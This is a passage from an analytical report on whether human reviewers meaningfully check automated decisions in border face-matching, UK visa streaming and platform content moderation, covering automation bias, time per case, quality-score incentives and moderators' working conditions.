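Passport gates may be worse. Fysh and Bindemann cite Frontex estimates that gates reject 5 to 10 per cent of genuine travellers and accept an impostor 0.1 per cent of the time. Suppose 100,000 travellers include ten impostors, and the gates reject all ten along with 5 per cent of everyone else. The officer then sees about 5,010 rejected travellers, of whom 99.8 per cent are genuine.

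Howard and colleagues expect officers in this position to get used to finding innocent reasons for a rejection, such as a new beard or bad lighting, and to overrule the gate. This can be just as thoughtless as rubber-stamping the gate's decisions. Officers who overruled nearly every rejection would look strongly independent under Wagner's criterion of authority, but they could still let through the few impostors the gate had caught.

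Routing produces a similar problem among the cases marked as safe. If a tool sorts visa applications well, very few of those it rates low risk should be refused. An officer who handles only these files rarely sees a bad one and will probably get worse at spotting them. The inspectors' doubts about green applications in Britain fit this pattern, although speed and the wording of the guidance could also explain them.

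In all these queues, a flag gives the reviewer reason to suspect a case, but real targets are rare, so experience leads the reviewer to expect that nothing is usually wrong. The face-matching experiments can't show which influence is stronger for a moderator or an analyst, because no system had flagged the pairs their participants judged.

### Scores instead of verdicts

Because instructions to ignore or check a label don't work well, researchers have tried changing what the screen shows. One idea is to replace the verdict with the score behind it. An officer who sees that a pair scored just above the match threshold has more reason to look again than one who sees only "match".

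Mueller and colleagues asked online volunteers in London to judge 160 pairs of faces, of which 10 per cent were mismatches. One group saw the face-matching software's similarity score and another saw only its verdict. Both groups improved by about the same amount. The group with scores sensibly moved its confidence further towards the software's answer when the score was far from the threshold. It was also less inclined to answer "match" than the group with verdicts.

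The software made no errors on these faces, however, so the experiment couldn't show whether a score helps people catch errors. Kokje and colleagues could test this, because their software was wrong about 7 per cent of the time. They added a similarity score to the verdict for 75 other volunteers, and overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point. All the benefit came from pairs the software had classified correctly. When the software was wrong, people did slightly worse with the score than without it, though the difference could be chance.

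A score seems to help people use good advice but not protect them from bad advice. This makes some sense, since a similarity score of 80 per cent looks like evidence even when the faces belong to different people.

Publishing the software's accuracy doesn't appear to help much either. In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues told 94 students that the software was right 95 per cent of the time, 70 per cent or at an unknown rate, although the software was always the same. The students' accuracy hardly differed between the three descriptions. Mueller and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who knew exactly how accurate a system was did better with its help than alone, but worse than the system by itself, because they missed its errors and overturned some of its correct decisions.

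### Judging first

A reviewer could instead record a judgement before the software's answer appears. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used this order with 129 online volunteers in the United States. For each pair of faces, participants made a judgement, saw an answer from a simulated system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and then gave a final decision. Their accuracy improved on average, but it fell on pairs where the system was wrong because some people gave up a correct first answer.

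This doesn't show that judging first is useless, because Hua and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the system's answer from the start. Such a group might have followed the errors even more often. The faces had also disappeared before the volunteers gave either answer, so they couldn't look again when the system disagreed with them, as an officer still holding the passport could.

Judging first also doesn't fully shield reviewers from the software's influence. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, everyone rated each pair before seeing the software's answer to it, but the first ratings still differed between people who saw scores and people who saw only verdicts. The software's answers to earlier pairs had evidently affected how people judged later ones.

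Another option is to keep the person's and the software's judgements separate and combine them afterwards. Fysh and Bindemann describe an experiment in which researchers did this for decisions about faces and achieved near-perfect results. It works best when people and software make different mistakes, because each can then make up for the other's. Combining the judgements adds nothing if the officer has already adopted the gate's answer.

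Recording the first judgement also helps an organisation find out whether its reviewers simply approve what the software suggests. If an analyst first writes "no concern", then sees a high risk score and issues a target, the record shows that the score changed her mind. Auditors could count such reversals and check how often the first answer was better. If the organisation records only the final decision, they can't tell whether an analyst agreed with the software or deferred to it.

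The method is harder to apply to a queue of flagged posts. A platform can hide the score and the suspected rule until the moderator has answered, but she still knows the post was flagged because it is in her queue. The platform would have to mix in unflagged posts, which takes time. White and colleagues propose something similar for passport offices, which could add known matches to the candidate lists to measure how many the staff miss.

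## How much time reviewers have for each decision

Reviewers need time to read a thread, check a bank statement or look twice at a photograph, and test cases also take up their time. Time is the first of Wagner's criteria for quasi-automation. It seems the easiest to check, since checking it requires only a clock and a count of cases, but many published figures are targets or workers' estimates, and an average may not describe any single decision well.

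### Reviewers, hours and cases

When a team clears its queue in a shift, its average time per case follows from three numbers:

time per case = (number of reviewers × length of shift) ÷ number of cases

Moderation managers call the time spent on each decision "handling time". *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, defines it as the time taken to review and decide on one piece of content, but some platforms use the term for the total time that several people spend on the same item.

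In the earlier example with a million posts, 20,000 went to moderators because they scored from 60 to 95. If 50 moderators each work an eight-hour shift, they have 1.44 million seconds in total, or 72 seconds per post. Suppose the platform then lowers the flagging threshold from 60 to 50 to catch more violations, which adds another 20,000 posts, 1,000 of them bad. With the same staff, the average time per post falls to 36 seconds.

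Whether this is an improvement depends on how many more mistakes the moderators make. If they caught 90 per cent of the 4,000 bad posts in the shorter queue, they removed 3,600. The longer queue contains 5,000, so they will remove more than before if they catch over 72 per cent. But the number of harmless posts has also risen, from 16,000 to 35,000. If moderators wrongly remove 5 per cent of these at the slower pace and 8 per cent when hurried, wrongful removals rise from 800 to 2,800.

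The platform could instead keep the average at 72 seconds and let half the posts wait, so users would wait longer for an answer. As TSPA points out, most of the time between a complaint and a decision is usually spent in the queue. A post can wait a day for a decision that takes 20 seconds, and a visa application can wait three weeks for one that takes six minutes. Regulators often look at the total wait because outsiders can check it. If a platform meets a legal deadline by speeding up its moderators instead of hiring more, the wait gets shorter but moderators have less time for each decision.

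Automation can give moderators more time for each post, but only if they are kept on. If language models clear half of the original queue, 50 moderators have 144 seconds for each remaining post, while 25 moderators still have 72 seconds. The remaining posts are probably harder in both cases.

### Seconds for moderators, minutes for visa staff

The lowest recent figure for moderators comes from India. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), Indian moderators routinely receive about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, which averages about 19 seconds per item. The university gives a range of 15 to 20 seconds. At 15 seconds per item, 1,500 items would take six and a quarter hours, leaving time for breaks and other work.

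*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which estimates the cost of having people review tweets, assumes that each reviewer handles 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds. It bases this rate on the range of 600 to 800 items a day that Paul Barrett of New York University reported in 2020, using the upper end because tweets are short. It also assumes that three people review each tweet, which brings the total review time to 108 seconds per tweet but doesn't give any reviewer more time to decide.

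Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, reports that about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, and that users and software flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook alone. If every moderator worked every day and each item needed one review, each moderator would have about 200 items a day, or about 2.4 minutes per item in an eight-hour shift.

The table compares these figures with those for border and visa staff. The conversions assume that moderators work eight hours a day and British visa staff seven and a half, without breaks.

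| Source | Year of figure | Job | Kind of figure | Cases per day | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontex, cited by Wagner | 2014 | Border officer | Average, method not given | – | 12 seconds |
| University of Queensland | 2025 | Moderator in India | Workers' reports | 1,500 | 19 seconds |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | 2026 | Moderator of tweets | Assumption | 800 | 36 seconds |
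| Barrett, cited in the same study | 2020 | Platform moderator | Reported workload | 600–800 | 36–48 seconds |
| Barrett | 2020 | Facebook and Instagram moderator | Calculation | 200 | 2.4 minutes |
| Independent Chief Inspector | 2016 | Visit visa officer, Istanbul | Measured average at its peak | 137 | 3.3 minutes |
| Independent Chief Inspector | 2017 | Istanbul, "super green" | Target | 100 | 4.5 minutes |
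| Independent Chief Inspector | 2017 | Croydon, green | Target | 75 | 6 minutes |
| Independent Chief Inspector | 2017 | Croydon, amber | Target | 35 | 13 minutes |
| Independent Chief Inspector | 2017 | Croydon, red | Target | 25 | 18 minutes |
| Neal | 2022–23 | Junior officer, non-complex | Target | 40–50 | 9–11 minutes |
| Neal | 2022–23 | Senior officer, complex | Target | 25 | 18 minutes |

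The calculation for Facebook gives three to four times as long per item as the workload Barrett reported. The gap could arise because moderators have days off, some items need more than one review, and the figure of three million excludes Instagram. If only two thirds of the staff worked on a given day, the average would fall to 1.6 minutes. But software may have handled some of the flagged items by itself, which would leave moderators more time for the rest. Dividing a company's flagged items by its staff therefore gives little more than an order of magnitude.

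Even the measured average of 137 decisions a day in Istanbul has this problem. Managers told the inspectors that they had borrowed officers from elsewhere and that some staff may have worked slightly longer days. If the office counted 10 officers but 13 did the work, the true average was 105 decisions each, or 4.3 minutes per decision in a day of normal length. The inspectors still thought three minutes left little time for careful consideration, particularly of amber and red applications.

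Frontex's figure of 12 seconds per traveller is the hardest to use. Wagner takes it from another publication and doesn't say how anyone measured it. At that rate an officer would process 300 travellers an hour. An average of 12 seconds also allows for some much longer conversations. If 95 travellers in 100 take eight seconds each, the other five can have almost a minute and a half each.

Every moderation figure in the table is higher than the three to five seconds Wagner described to Canadian legislators. A moderator working at that speed for eight hours would decide on 5,760 to 9,600 items, about four to six times the Indian workload. Three to five seconds is a poor general estimate for moderators, though some queues may well move that fast, particularly if they consist of obvious spam.

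### How Indian moderators save time

The Indian figure comes from *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025, *New Media & Society*), one of the few studies of how moderators reach their decisions. The researchers interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India, who reviewed posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East that software or users had flagged.

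The researchers also watched some of the moderators work over screen share. One was a 28-year-old who moderated audio for an Indian social media platform. Ending a live stream or removing a post took her two steps, while reducing its visibility took four. She told the researchers that she would never recommend reducing visibility because it took time.

In *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed*, an account of their own study, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) report that one moderator skipped items that needed reduced visibility. Impersonations, for example, often stayed on the platform until another moderator dealt with them. The University of Queensland reports that moderators on some platforms were instead more likely to remove such posts altogether, because removal took fewer steps.

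One of these shortcuts leaves a misleading account fully visible, and the other removes a post that should only have been made harder to find. A moderator could use either, depending on whether the software lets her skip an item. In both cases, the number of clicks influences her decision, although it has nothing to do with what the user posted.

Suppose two clicks take four seconds and four clicks take eight. Over 100 items, the slower option adds just under seven minutes, enough time to review another 21 items at 19 seconds each. A moderator with a target therefore has a reason to avoid it, and a platform could remove that incentive by giving both options the same number of steps. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend this, along with separate queues for different kinds of violation and a rulebook that moderators can consult quickly.

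Another moderator checked text and images with a tool that highlighted suspect words in yellow. Her supervisor told her to remove every highlighted word from profiles. The researchers watched her delete the words without considering the context, so she would presumably have deleted one used in a joke as well as one used in an insult. Software could have done this, which makes her work one of the clearest examples of Wagner's rubber stamp.

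But lack of time may not have been the main reason. Her instructions required her to delete the yellow words even if she had ten minutes for each profile, so her case is better evidence about authority than about speed.

Over time, moderators also reduced the platforms' long rulebooks to short lists of clear violations that they could remember. Chatterjee and colleagues describe four influences on the final judgement: recognising patterns, personal perceptions, knowledge shared with colleagues and finding efficient ways to work. They argue that this produces plausible decisions rather than consistent ones. Experienced people in many jobs use shortcuts like these, and a good one could save time without adding errors. But a list of clear violations helps much less when a slogan is an insult in one country and a football chant in another.

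The study can't show how common these habits are, because sixteen moderators are too few and conditions may differ in Manila or Dublin. The researchers also didn't measure the moderators' accuracy at different speeds. They add to the press reports that Wagner used by directly observing how moderators save time, including cases where they followed the software and others where they ignored its flag.

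### More time for the hard cases

If most of a queue is easy, a short average review time may still leave enough time for the difficult cases. Suppose a moderator reviews 800 posts in eight hours, an average of 36 seconds each. If 720 are easy and take 30 seconds each, she has 90 seconds for each of the other 80. If the easy ones take 35 seconds, she has only 45 seconds for each difficult one.

Small changes in workload therefore greatly affect the time available for hard cases. If her employer raises the target to 900 posts, the average time per post drops by only four seconds. But if a tenth of the posts are still hard and each easy one still takes 30 seconds, the time for each hard post falls from 90 seconds to 50.

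Hiring more moderators can give each of them more time for difficult decisions, which is partly why Barrett recommended that platforms double the number. With 400 posts a day instead of 800, and 30 seconds for each easy one, the moderator would have seven and a half minutes for each hard post, five times as long as before. This works only if the platform doesn't use the extra staff to review more posts, and if moderators spend the time they save on the hard ones. They may not always do so, as the audio moderator in India skipped some of her hard posts.

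Mild posts can take longer to judge than severe ones. A moderator may recognise an execution video at once but need a minute to decide whether a sarcastic comment about a religion breaks the rules. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of software that tones down hateful language before moderators read it, cites research finding that commercial moderators often prefer a few severe cases to many mildly offensive ones, which take more time and thought. Its own participants took longer over the toned-down posts, though they reported about the same level of fatigue.

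British visa offices at least set different targets for applications with different ratings. Croydon received 23,643 visit visa applications in January and February 2017, of which 57 per cent were rated green, 15 per cent amber and 27 per cent red. Officers working exactly to target would have averaged a little over ten minutes per application, with six minutes for each green one and 18 for each red one.

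The software therefore influenced how long an officer spent on each file. An officer who found something odd in a green application could investigate it, but that took time from other files. If the tool wrongly rated a doubtful application green, the officer had little time under the target to discover the mistake, which could lead to a second error.

Neal reported in 2023 that, under the later routing system, junior officers got no credit towards their target for applications they passed to a senior colleague. They passed on about 15 per cent of the non-complex applications received on 1 November 2022. At that rate, an officer with a target of 40 decisions would have to open about 47 files, which leaves less than ten minutes for each instead of eleven. Officers told the inspectors that they could meet their targets when they got family or group applications but otherwise sometimes struggled.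 A family of five may count as five decisions even though the officer reads one set of bank statements.

TSPA recommends averages mainly for groups of similar cases, and also describes measuring the share of reviews that take longer than a set time. Knowing how long moderators spend on ambiguous posts would help answer Wagner's question, but published figures usually give only one average for the entire queue.

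### Deadlines and deference

Time pressure could make reviewers less accurate and also make them defer to software. Hua, Hancock and Carragher tested this with volunteers who judged faces before and after seeing a simulated system's answer. Time pressure made the volunteers rely more on the system.

Such reliance can be sensible. The system in the experiment was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Suppose a person is right about 80 per cent of the pairs with plenty of time and 70 per cent in a hurry. They have more reason to trust the system when they are hurried, and following it may raise their average accuracy. But the main reason for having a person check is to catch the system's errors, and someone who accepts every answer misses all 77 errors it makes in 1,000 pairs.

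An employer who measures only average accuracy might not notice if reviewers catch fewer of the software's mistakes, because decisions could still become faster and more accurate overall.

More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The labels influenced Howard's volunteers even though they had no time limit. In White's experiment, ordinary passport staff and specialist examiners both had 18 seconds for each list of faces, about as long as an Indian moderator has for one item, but the examiners did much better. The ordinary staff might have improved with a minute, but the experiment suggests that who does the checking can matter as much as how long they have.

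A deadline in an experiment also works differently from a daily target. A volunteer who has 18 seconds for each list can't carry unused time over to the next, but a moderator with a daily target can divide her time unevenly. She may spend two minutes on an obscure political post and make up the time by approving the next ten flags without much thought. She would then have made a real decision about the first post and rubber-stamped the other ten.

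### Is a fast reviewer a rubber stamp?

Reviewers can't examine some material carefully in a very short time. A moderator with 19 seconds can't watch a two-minute video at normal speed, so unless the violation comes early, she has to rely on the flag, the title or a few frames. But 19 seconds is plenty of time to review an advertisement for counterfeit watches.

Visa officers have minutes for each decision, so it is harder to draw conclusions from their speed alone. The two offices that the Independent Chief Inspector examined in 2017 allow a rough comparison. From August to October 2016, officers in Croydon averaged between 34 and 59 visit visa decisions a day, which gave them about 8 to 13 minutes for each. Officers in Istanbul averaged between 72 and 117, which gave them about 4 to 6 minutes.

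The inspectors sampled 80 family visit applications from each office for the same months. In 19 of the Croydon files and 16 of the Istanbul files, they couldn't tell from the documents kept whether the decision was reasonable. Officers must also record why they granted a visa. These notes were incomplete or generic in 25 of 40 Croydon files and none of the 40 Istanbul files, although Istanbul was the much faster office.

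Thirteen of the Croydon notes used the same template, with slight variations. It included a statement that the officer had considered the applicant's circumstances, but no description of them. A similar note, for a man visiting his British wife, listed extra checks that nobody had carried out, which the Home Office called an error.

Judged by minutes per case, Istanbul would seem to have had more rubber-stamping, but the written reasons suggest that Croydon did. This comparison doesn't show that working faster improves decisions, because the offices handled applications from different countries and Istanbul's may have been simpler. Croydon was also short of managers, and its staff said they had local instructions to use the template, though the Home Office denied issuing local guidance. An officer who wrote a poor note may also have read the file properly.

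The time also has to cover tasks other than reading and deciding. Croydon's officers had to photocopy documents themselves, and managers said the targets made no allowance for this. In Istanbul, local staff could help. Six minutes in Croydon might therefore leave less time for the evidence than five in Istanbul.

The staff who entered application data under the later system had similar amounts of time. Their daily targets were 50 applications in Liverpool, or about nine minutes each, and 70 in Croydon, or about six and a half minutes each. Neal's inspectors received no explanation for the difference. In that time, staff had to confirm names and other personal details, link documents, look for earlier applications and enter the information that the routing tool needed. Because of these tasks, someone with several minutes per file could still say that staff were just looking for "trigger words".

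Some reviewers couldn't make a real judgement however long they had, because they didn't understand the language. Bereket Tsegay, who spoke Amharic, moderated TikTok videos in Kenya, many of them in languages he didn't know, such as Dinka. According to Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026), he usually left a video up if it looked harmless and nobody had reported it. If many people had reported it, he took it down.

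Review time is more useful for ruling out careful review than for confirming it. A few seconds for a long video or a full visa application is strong evidence of rubber-stamping, but several minutes may only mean that the reviewer has other tasks. Platforms already log when moderators open and close each case, so they could compare the time moderators spend on correct and false flags for content of similar length. If moderators approve the false flags just as quickly, they probably aren't noticing the errors.

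## Working conditions, targets and quality scores

A reviewer who notices that a flag is wrong may still approve it to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. A moderator who rejects a flag may lose part of her pay if an auditor sides with the software. Under the streaming tool, a visa officer who wanted to grant a red application had to find a manager to approve it. Either of them could agree with the software without trusting it. Wagner's criteria cover a reviewer's authority and support but not her pay or contract, which affect whether she can risk using that authority.

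### Who employs the moderators

Platforms typically buy moderation from outsourcing companies such as Accenture, Concentrix, Telus Digital and Teleperformance. *The People Behind the Screens*, a report by the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, says that the platform largely determines the training, rules, software and performance measures, while the contractor employs the staff. A moderator who thinks a rule is mistaken can tell her team leader, but their employer didn't write the rule and can't change it. UNI says that in several cases, workers who complained or tried to organise faced threats that the contract would be moved to another country.

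UNI surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than forty in six countries. Many interviewees said that up to half of their pay came from productivity bonuses. Suppose a moderator earns $600 a month, half of it a bonus that she loses if she misses her targets for speed and accuracy. She is fairly sure that a flagged post is harmless, but she thinks the auditor would probably remove it. Leaving it up puts her $300 bonus at risk, while removing it carries no risk for her unless the user appeals and somebody traces the mistake to her.

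Secrecy agreements make it harder to raise such problems outside the company. UNI reports that employers often introduce these agreements during initial training and that the agreements discourage workers from talking about their conditions. Some secrecy is reasonable, since moderators see private messages and other personal data. But *Social media moderators' lives are getting worse*, a 2025 commentary by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), reports that Facebook moderators in Ghana couldn't tell their families what they did or whom they worked for. If a moderator under those terms sees the software repeatedly flag a harmless slogan, they can report it only to people who may have no power to fix it.

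Some moderators also depend on their employer for a work permit or housing. Losing the job could mean leaving the country, so they risk much more than the bonus when they argue with a supervisor.

Organising could protect individuals who speak up, but it has been risky. UNI cites media reports that Telus Digital dismissed moderators in Türkiye who tried to form a union. In Germany, the company suspended a union member who had spoken to the Bundestag, the national parliament, and reinstated him after his union took legal action. Teleperformance, by contrast, signed a global agreement with UNI in 2022, and its moderators in Colombia have since organised and secured a collective agreement.

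Teleperformance also runs the operation in Ghana. Lawyers who visited the workers told TBIJ the conditions were the worst they had seen in six years of working with moderators. Teleperformance replied that it provides a wellbeing programme and pays a base rate of more than double the minimum wage. Meta said its contracts require pay above the local industry standard. Both replies are compatible with the complaints about low pay, because double a very low minimum wage can still be low.

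### How a quality score works

In a typical quality check, an auditor decides a sample of a moderator's posts again, and every mismatch counts as the moderator's error:

quality score = decisions that match the auditor's ÷ decisions audited

The auditor's answer is therefore correct by definition. A moderator can usually dispute an error, but until she wins, her decision counts as a mistake, even if she understood the post better than the auditor did.

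For *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 current and former moderators and other safety staff at TikTok's London offices. A branch of the Communication Workers Union supported the work, and Gebrekidan doesn't explain how she chose the interviewees, so the interviews are better evidence of how the system felt to them than of how it worked on average. They described speed targets and an accuracy target of more than 90 per cent, with lower pay for lower accuracy.

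One of them, whom Gebrekidan calls Julius, said that quality analysts settled disagreements over a post. A moderator who scored below 90 per cent at least three times in a row could end up on a "performance improvement plan", which he described as a way of getting rid of people. Moderators often disputed the errors, and he found the back and forth stressful and a waste of time.

A score based on a small sample can also fall below the target by chance. Suppose a moderator would match the auditor on 92 per cent of all her posts. If the auditor checks 50 of them a week, she will score below 90 per cent in about one week in five. Over a year, she has roughly a 30 per cent chance of three such weeks in a row, although her work hasn't changed.

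Julius added that moderators competed for bonuses and that someone who did just 0.2 per cent better than a colleague might get one when the colleague didn't. If he meant percentage points of accuracy, that is one post in 500, so a single disputed decision about a sarcastic comment could determine who got the bonus.

### Predicting the auditor

Moderators in this position have a reason to learn what the auditor will decide, which isn't always the right decision. Suppose every post has a right answer, either "remove" or "leave up", and the auditor finds it 90 per cent of the time. One moderator is equally accurate, but her mistakes are independent of the auditor's. The two agree when both are right (81 per cent of posts) and when both are wrong (1 per cent), so she scores 82 per cent.

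A colleague has learned to predict the auditor's decision 95 per cent of the time, whether the auditor is right or wrong. She gives the right answer on 85.5 per cent of posts by matching a correct auditor, and on another 0.5 per cent by accidentally disagreeing with a mistaken one.

| Moderator | Right answers | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each post herself | 90% | 82% |
| Predicts the auditor | 86% | 95% |

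Only the less accurate moderator meets a 90 per cent target. The example exaggerates the gap, because moderators and auditors who read the same rulebook tend to make some of the same mistakes, which would raise the more accurate moderator's score. But as long as their mistakes differ, a moderator can score higher by copying the auditor's.

A moderator who tries to match the auditor's decisions won't always follow the software. In the earlier example with a million posts, 80 per cent of the flagged posts were harmless, so a moderator who approved every flag would score badly with a competent auditor. But in a queue where 95 per cent of the posts are harmless, she could leave everything up without reading it and still score about 95 per cent. The risk that moderators will defer to the software is greatest when auditors usually uphold its flags, because approving a flag is then also the safest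 way to match the auditor.

Sometimes the auditor and the moderator make the same mistake because they see the same screen. If neither can see the photograph of the wasps' nest, both will probably remove "Kill them all before they spread", and the quality score will count the removal as correct.

The Indian moderator whose supervisor told her to delete every highlighted word faced a similar problem. An auditor who followed the same instruction would record an error if she left a harmless joke in a profile.

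### Why platforms want consistency

Platforms have good reasons to want moderators to agree. Two users who post the same picture can fairly expect the same result, whoever is on shift. Rules are also easier to follow when moderators enforce them predictably. And platforms train classifiers on moderators' decisions, so disagreement among moderators makes the training data less reliable.

For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in technology companies and civil society. Participants thought good moderation should be consistent but should also take account of a post's circumstances. These aims can conflict when a moderator has a few seconds to apply a global rule. For example, a moderator who considers only the word can't distinguish an attacker's slur from a victim's quotation of it.

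An auditor who has time to read the thread and knows the language can reward attention to context, so matching that auditor's decisions would be a sign of skill. But if the auditor also has a quota and sees little more than the moderator saw, the score mainly measures whether two hurried people reached the same answer. Gebrekidan describes one analyst who had been a moderator and then a trust and safety worker. She would have known the moderators' job well, but that experience doesn't supply missing context.

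Frequent rule changes make it harder for moderators to predict the auditor's answers. A moderator in Colombia told UNI that the quality standard changed every month. One of Gebrekidan's interviewees in London said that policies and targets changed every quarter. Moderators who have learned how auditors treat a phrase may have to relearn this, which leaves them less attention for the posts.

Speed scores add to the pressure. Another London moderator said that toilet breaks, meetings and wellness sessions all reduced her "utilisation", the share of her shift she spent on reviews. If a platform treats time spent disputing an error the same way, a moderator who tries to restore her quality score may lower her utilisation.

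### Disturbing material

According to Gebrekidan, a London moderator might review 1,000 videos in a day, of which about 3 per cent, or about 30, could be graphic. Interviewees described videos of child abuse, killings and suicide, some of which began harmlessly. Sofia, another pseudonym, said her two weeks of training had mostly covered policy.

This material can affect judgement as well as health. A moderator in Türkiye told UNI that after a while, watching someone cut their arms provoked no more reaction than watching someone eat. A London moderator said he automatically compared each violent video with worse ones he had seen. If he did this when applying a rule about graphic violence, he might leave up a video that a new colleague would remove. Neither account includes a test of the moderator's decisions, so it is unclear how often this happens.

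Quality checks have also increased moderators' exposure to disturbing material. Some moderators told UNI that after an error they had to watch the same disturbing video again until they gave the correct answer. The employer meant this to help them learn, but it gives moderators a strong reason to choose the answer they expect the auditor to want.

Tools meant to protect moderators may hurt their scores. Some platforms blur graphic images, but workers told UNI that they had to remove the blur to label details precisely, and that using it lowered their measured performance. Two moderators could switch off disturbing content, but when they did, they often received few or no tasks and were not paid for the time without work.

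UNI wants platforms to cap moderators' exposure to the worst material at one hour a day and to drop quotas for reviewing it. The cap would matter most for people in specialised queues, such as one worker whose team leader assigned all the sexually explicit content to them. At the London pace of 172 videos an hour, 30 graphic videos take about ten minutes, so a moderator with a mixed queue would usually stay under the cap. Dropping the quotas would help both groups, because they could look away or take a break without falling behind.

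### What the health evidence supports

Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, Kenya, moderated Facebook for Meta until it laid off the moderators, who then took legal action against Meta. TBIJ reports that clinicians have since diagnosed former Sama workers with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) caused by their work. People with PTSD may relive traumatic events through flashbacks or nightmares. Sama called the wider allegations about its treatment of workers "disappointing and inaccurate" and said it invested heavily in training and wellness programmes.

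A diagnosis is stronger evidence of illness than a survey answer. But TBIJ doesn't say how many people the clinicians assessed, how they chose them or which methods they used. Ill workers are also more likely to join a lawsuit about their health, so even if every claimant had PTSD, this would not show how common it is among all Facebook moderators.

UNI's evidence consists of self-reports. In its survey, 81 per cent of moderators said their employer needed to do more to support their mental health. This is a judgement about the employer that a moderator in good health could share. People who answer a union's survey may also be less happy with their jobs than other moderators.

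UNI also reports that complaints about mental health were half as common among respondents who felt adequately trained. The survey can't show whether the training protected them. Employers that train people well may also offer better support or less disturbing work, and people who become ill may look back on their training more critically.

Several of Gebrekidan's 11 interviewees described burnout, lasting memories of particular videos or changes in personality. One said that watching conspiracy videos had affected his own thinking. These accounts show how some moderators experience the work, but the sample is too small to estimate how many are ill, and the study included no clinical assessment.

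The employers' wellness programmes don't settle the question either. Sofia said some colleagues found the sessions helpful but she didn't. Another moderator told UNI that the therapist was only there to assess whether workers were still fit for the job. Workers who believe that may not report symptoms, and the employer's records would then understate the problem.

### TikTok's cuts in London

In June 2025 TikTok announced plans to expand its British workforce to 3,000 by adding more than 500 jobs. In August it announced up to 500 redundancies, all of them in trust and safety, the department that includes moderators. Gebrekidan reports that more than 400 people had lost their jobs by November and that TikTok was moving the work to contractors in Portugal. Julius said the department once also had offices in Berlin, Barcelona and Amsterdam, but only London and Dublin remained.

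Gebrekidan conducted her interviews before the August cuts, so they describe the job while moderators still had it and can't show how well software or contractors did it afterwards.

According to Gebrekidan, TikTok presented the changes as a way to cut costs, work more efficiently and improve safety. Its press team also said that the trauma the work causes moderators was a major reason for relying more on AI. Gebrekidan calls this a "fig leaf" for moving the work abroad.

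The company's argument holds when software removes a video of a killing before anyone watches it, because someone is spared from seeing it. But if a contractor's employee in Portugal watches the video instead of an employee in London, the exposure has only moved to another person. Gebrekidan doesn't report how many reviews went to software and how many to contractors, and without those numbers we can't judge how much harm the change prevented.

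TikTok had moved exposure to graphic videos between countries before. Moderators it hired through Teleperformance in places such as Nairobi used to watch the most graphic videos in a first round, and London staff saw what was left. When TikTok ended the two-round system, London staff saw more disturbing videos without extra pay.

Repeated restructuring can also waste a moderator's knowledge. A moderator whom Gebrekidan calls Khalid first reviewed posts from his home country in his own language. TikTok closed that team and gave its work to contractors, then did the same with the live-video team he joined next. He ended up moderating live videos in English. He may have been good at that too, but his knowledge of his home country's politics and slang would have helped much less. By Wagner's criterion of qualification for the specific task, this was a loss for both Khalid and the company.

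The cuts also affected union organising. Gebrekidan estimates that London had about 500 trust and safety staff and that the group trying to unionise was roughly the same size. If that is right, the redundancies could have removed most of the people who would have voted on recognising a union. Gebrekidan calls the cuts union-busting, but she doesn't cite a ruling that they were unlawful, and the other explanations could also be true.

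### Managers and targets in visa offices

In 2016 and early 2017, the visa office in Croydon had too few managers to do quality checks properly. It had agreed to employ eight, but the Independent Chief Inspector reports that it had two in August 2016, six in November and five in January 2017.

The office had also been short of officers, with about 20 in August against an agreed 30. By December it had 35, but "fee paid" officers on short-term contracts filled nearly 14 of those posts. They could decide when to work, which made it hard to plan.

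In January and February 2017, officers made more than 3,600 visit visa decisions that went against the streaming tool's green or red rating. If the five managers had checked all of them and shared the work equally, each would have had about 18 to check every working day, on top of their other duties. An officer could reasonably feel that disagreeing with the tool made trouble for everyone, but many disagreed anyway. A manager could also give approval orally, so the delay for the officer may often have been short.

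Officers learned little from the checks. Managers often corrected minor errors without telling the officers who had made them. "I've never had any feedback, so I assume that all my decisions are correct", one officer told the inspectors. Others had received feedback only on their output. One had received an email telling them to do better against the daily target, with no advice on how.

Istanbul managed better, filling a gap among its managers by temporarily promoting four officers in turn. Staff there said their managers supported them and talked to them every day. From January 2017, Istanbul's managers sent any mistake they found back to the officer to correct. However, managers in both offices worried that an officer promoted only temporarily might be reluctant to challenge a colleague's decision.

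By 2022–23, when Neal's inspectors visited, junior officers had a reason to avoid doubt, because files they passed to a senior colleague didn't count towards their targets.

Suppose a junior officer spends eight minutes on a file and becomes uneasy about the applicant's bank statements. Granting the visa counts as one decision, but passing the file on counts as none, so she would get no credit for those eight minutes. If she passes the file on after one minute because it matches a few risk indicators, she loses only that minute. The rule therefore discourages officers from passing on files after careful reading much more than after a glance.

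Officers passed on many applications, so the incentive didn't control their decisions. Managers told Neal's inspectors that quality mattered more than quantity and that they adjusted targets for people who consistently struggled. But officers said their monthly conversations with managers focused on quantity.

The same officers were mostly happy with their managers, and in both Croydon and Liverpool described them as approachable. Teams sat together, with a senior caseworker nearby to give advice. One employee said, "This is the happiest I have been as a civil servant". Staff generally described their monthly meetings as useful and concerned with wellbeing and development, which doesn't fit well with the complaint about quantity. Different managers may have run the meetings differently, or a supportive manager may still have asked about the numbers.

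Such support matters for Wagner's claim because an officer who can ask an experienced colleague about an odd file has a realistic way to question the routing, even under a demanding target. But support can't replace checking. Reviewers were meant to examine 10 per cent of both complex and non-complex decisions, but the inspectors found that fewer reviews were done when many new staff arrived, which is when mistakes are most likely.

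### The Border Force survey

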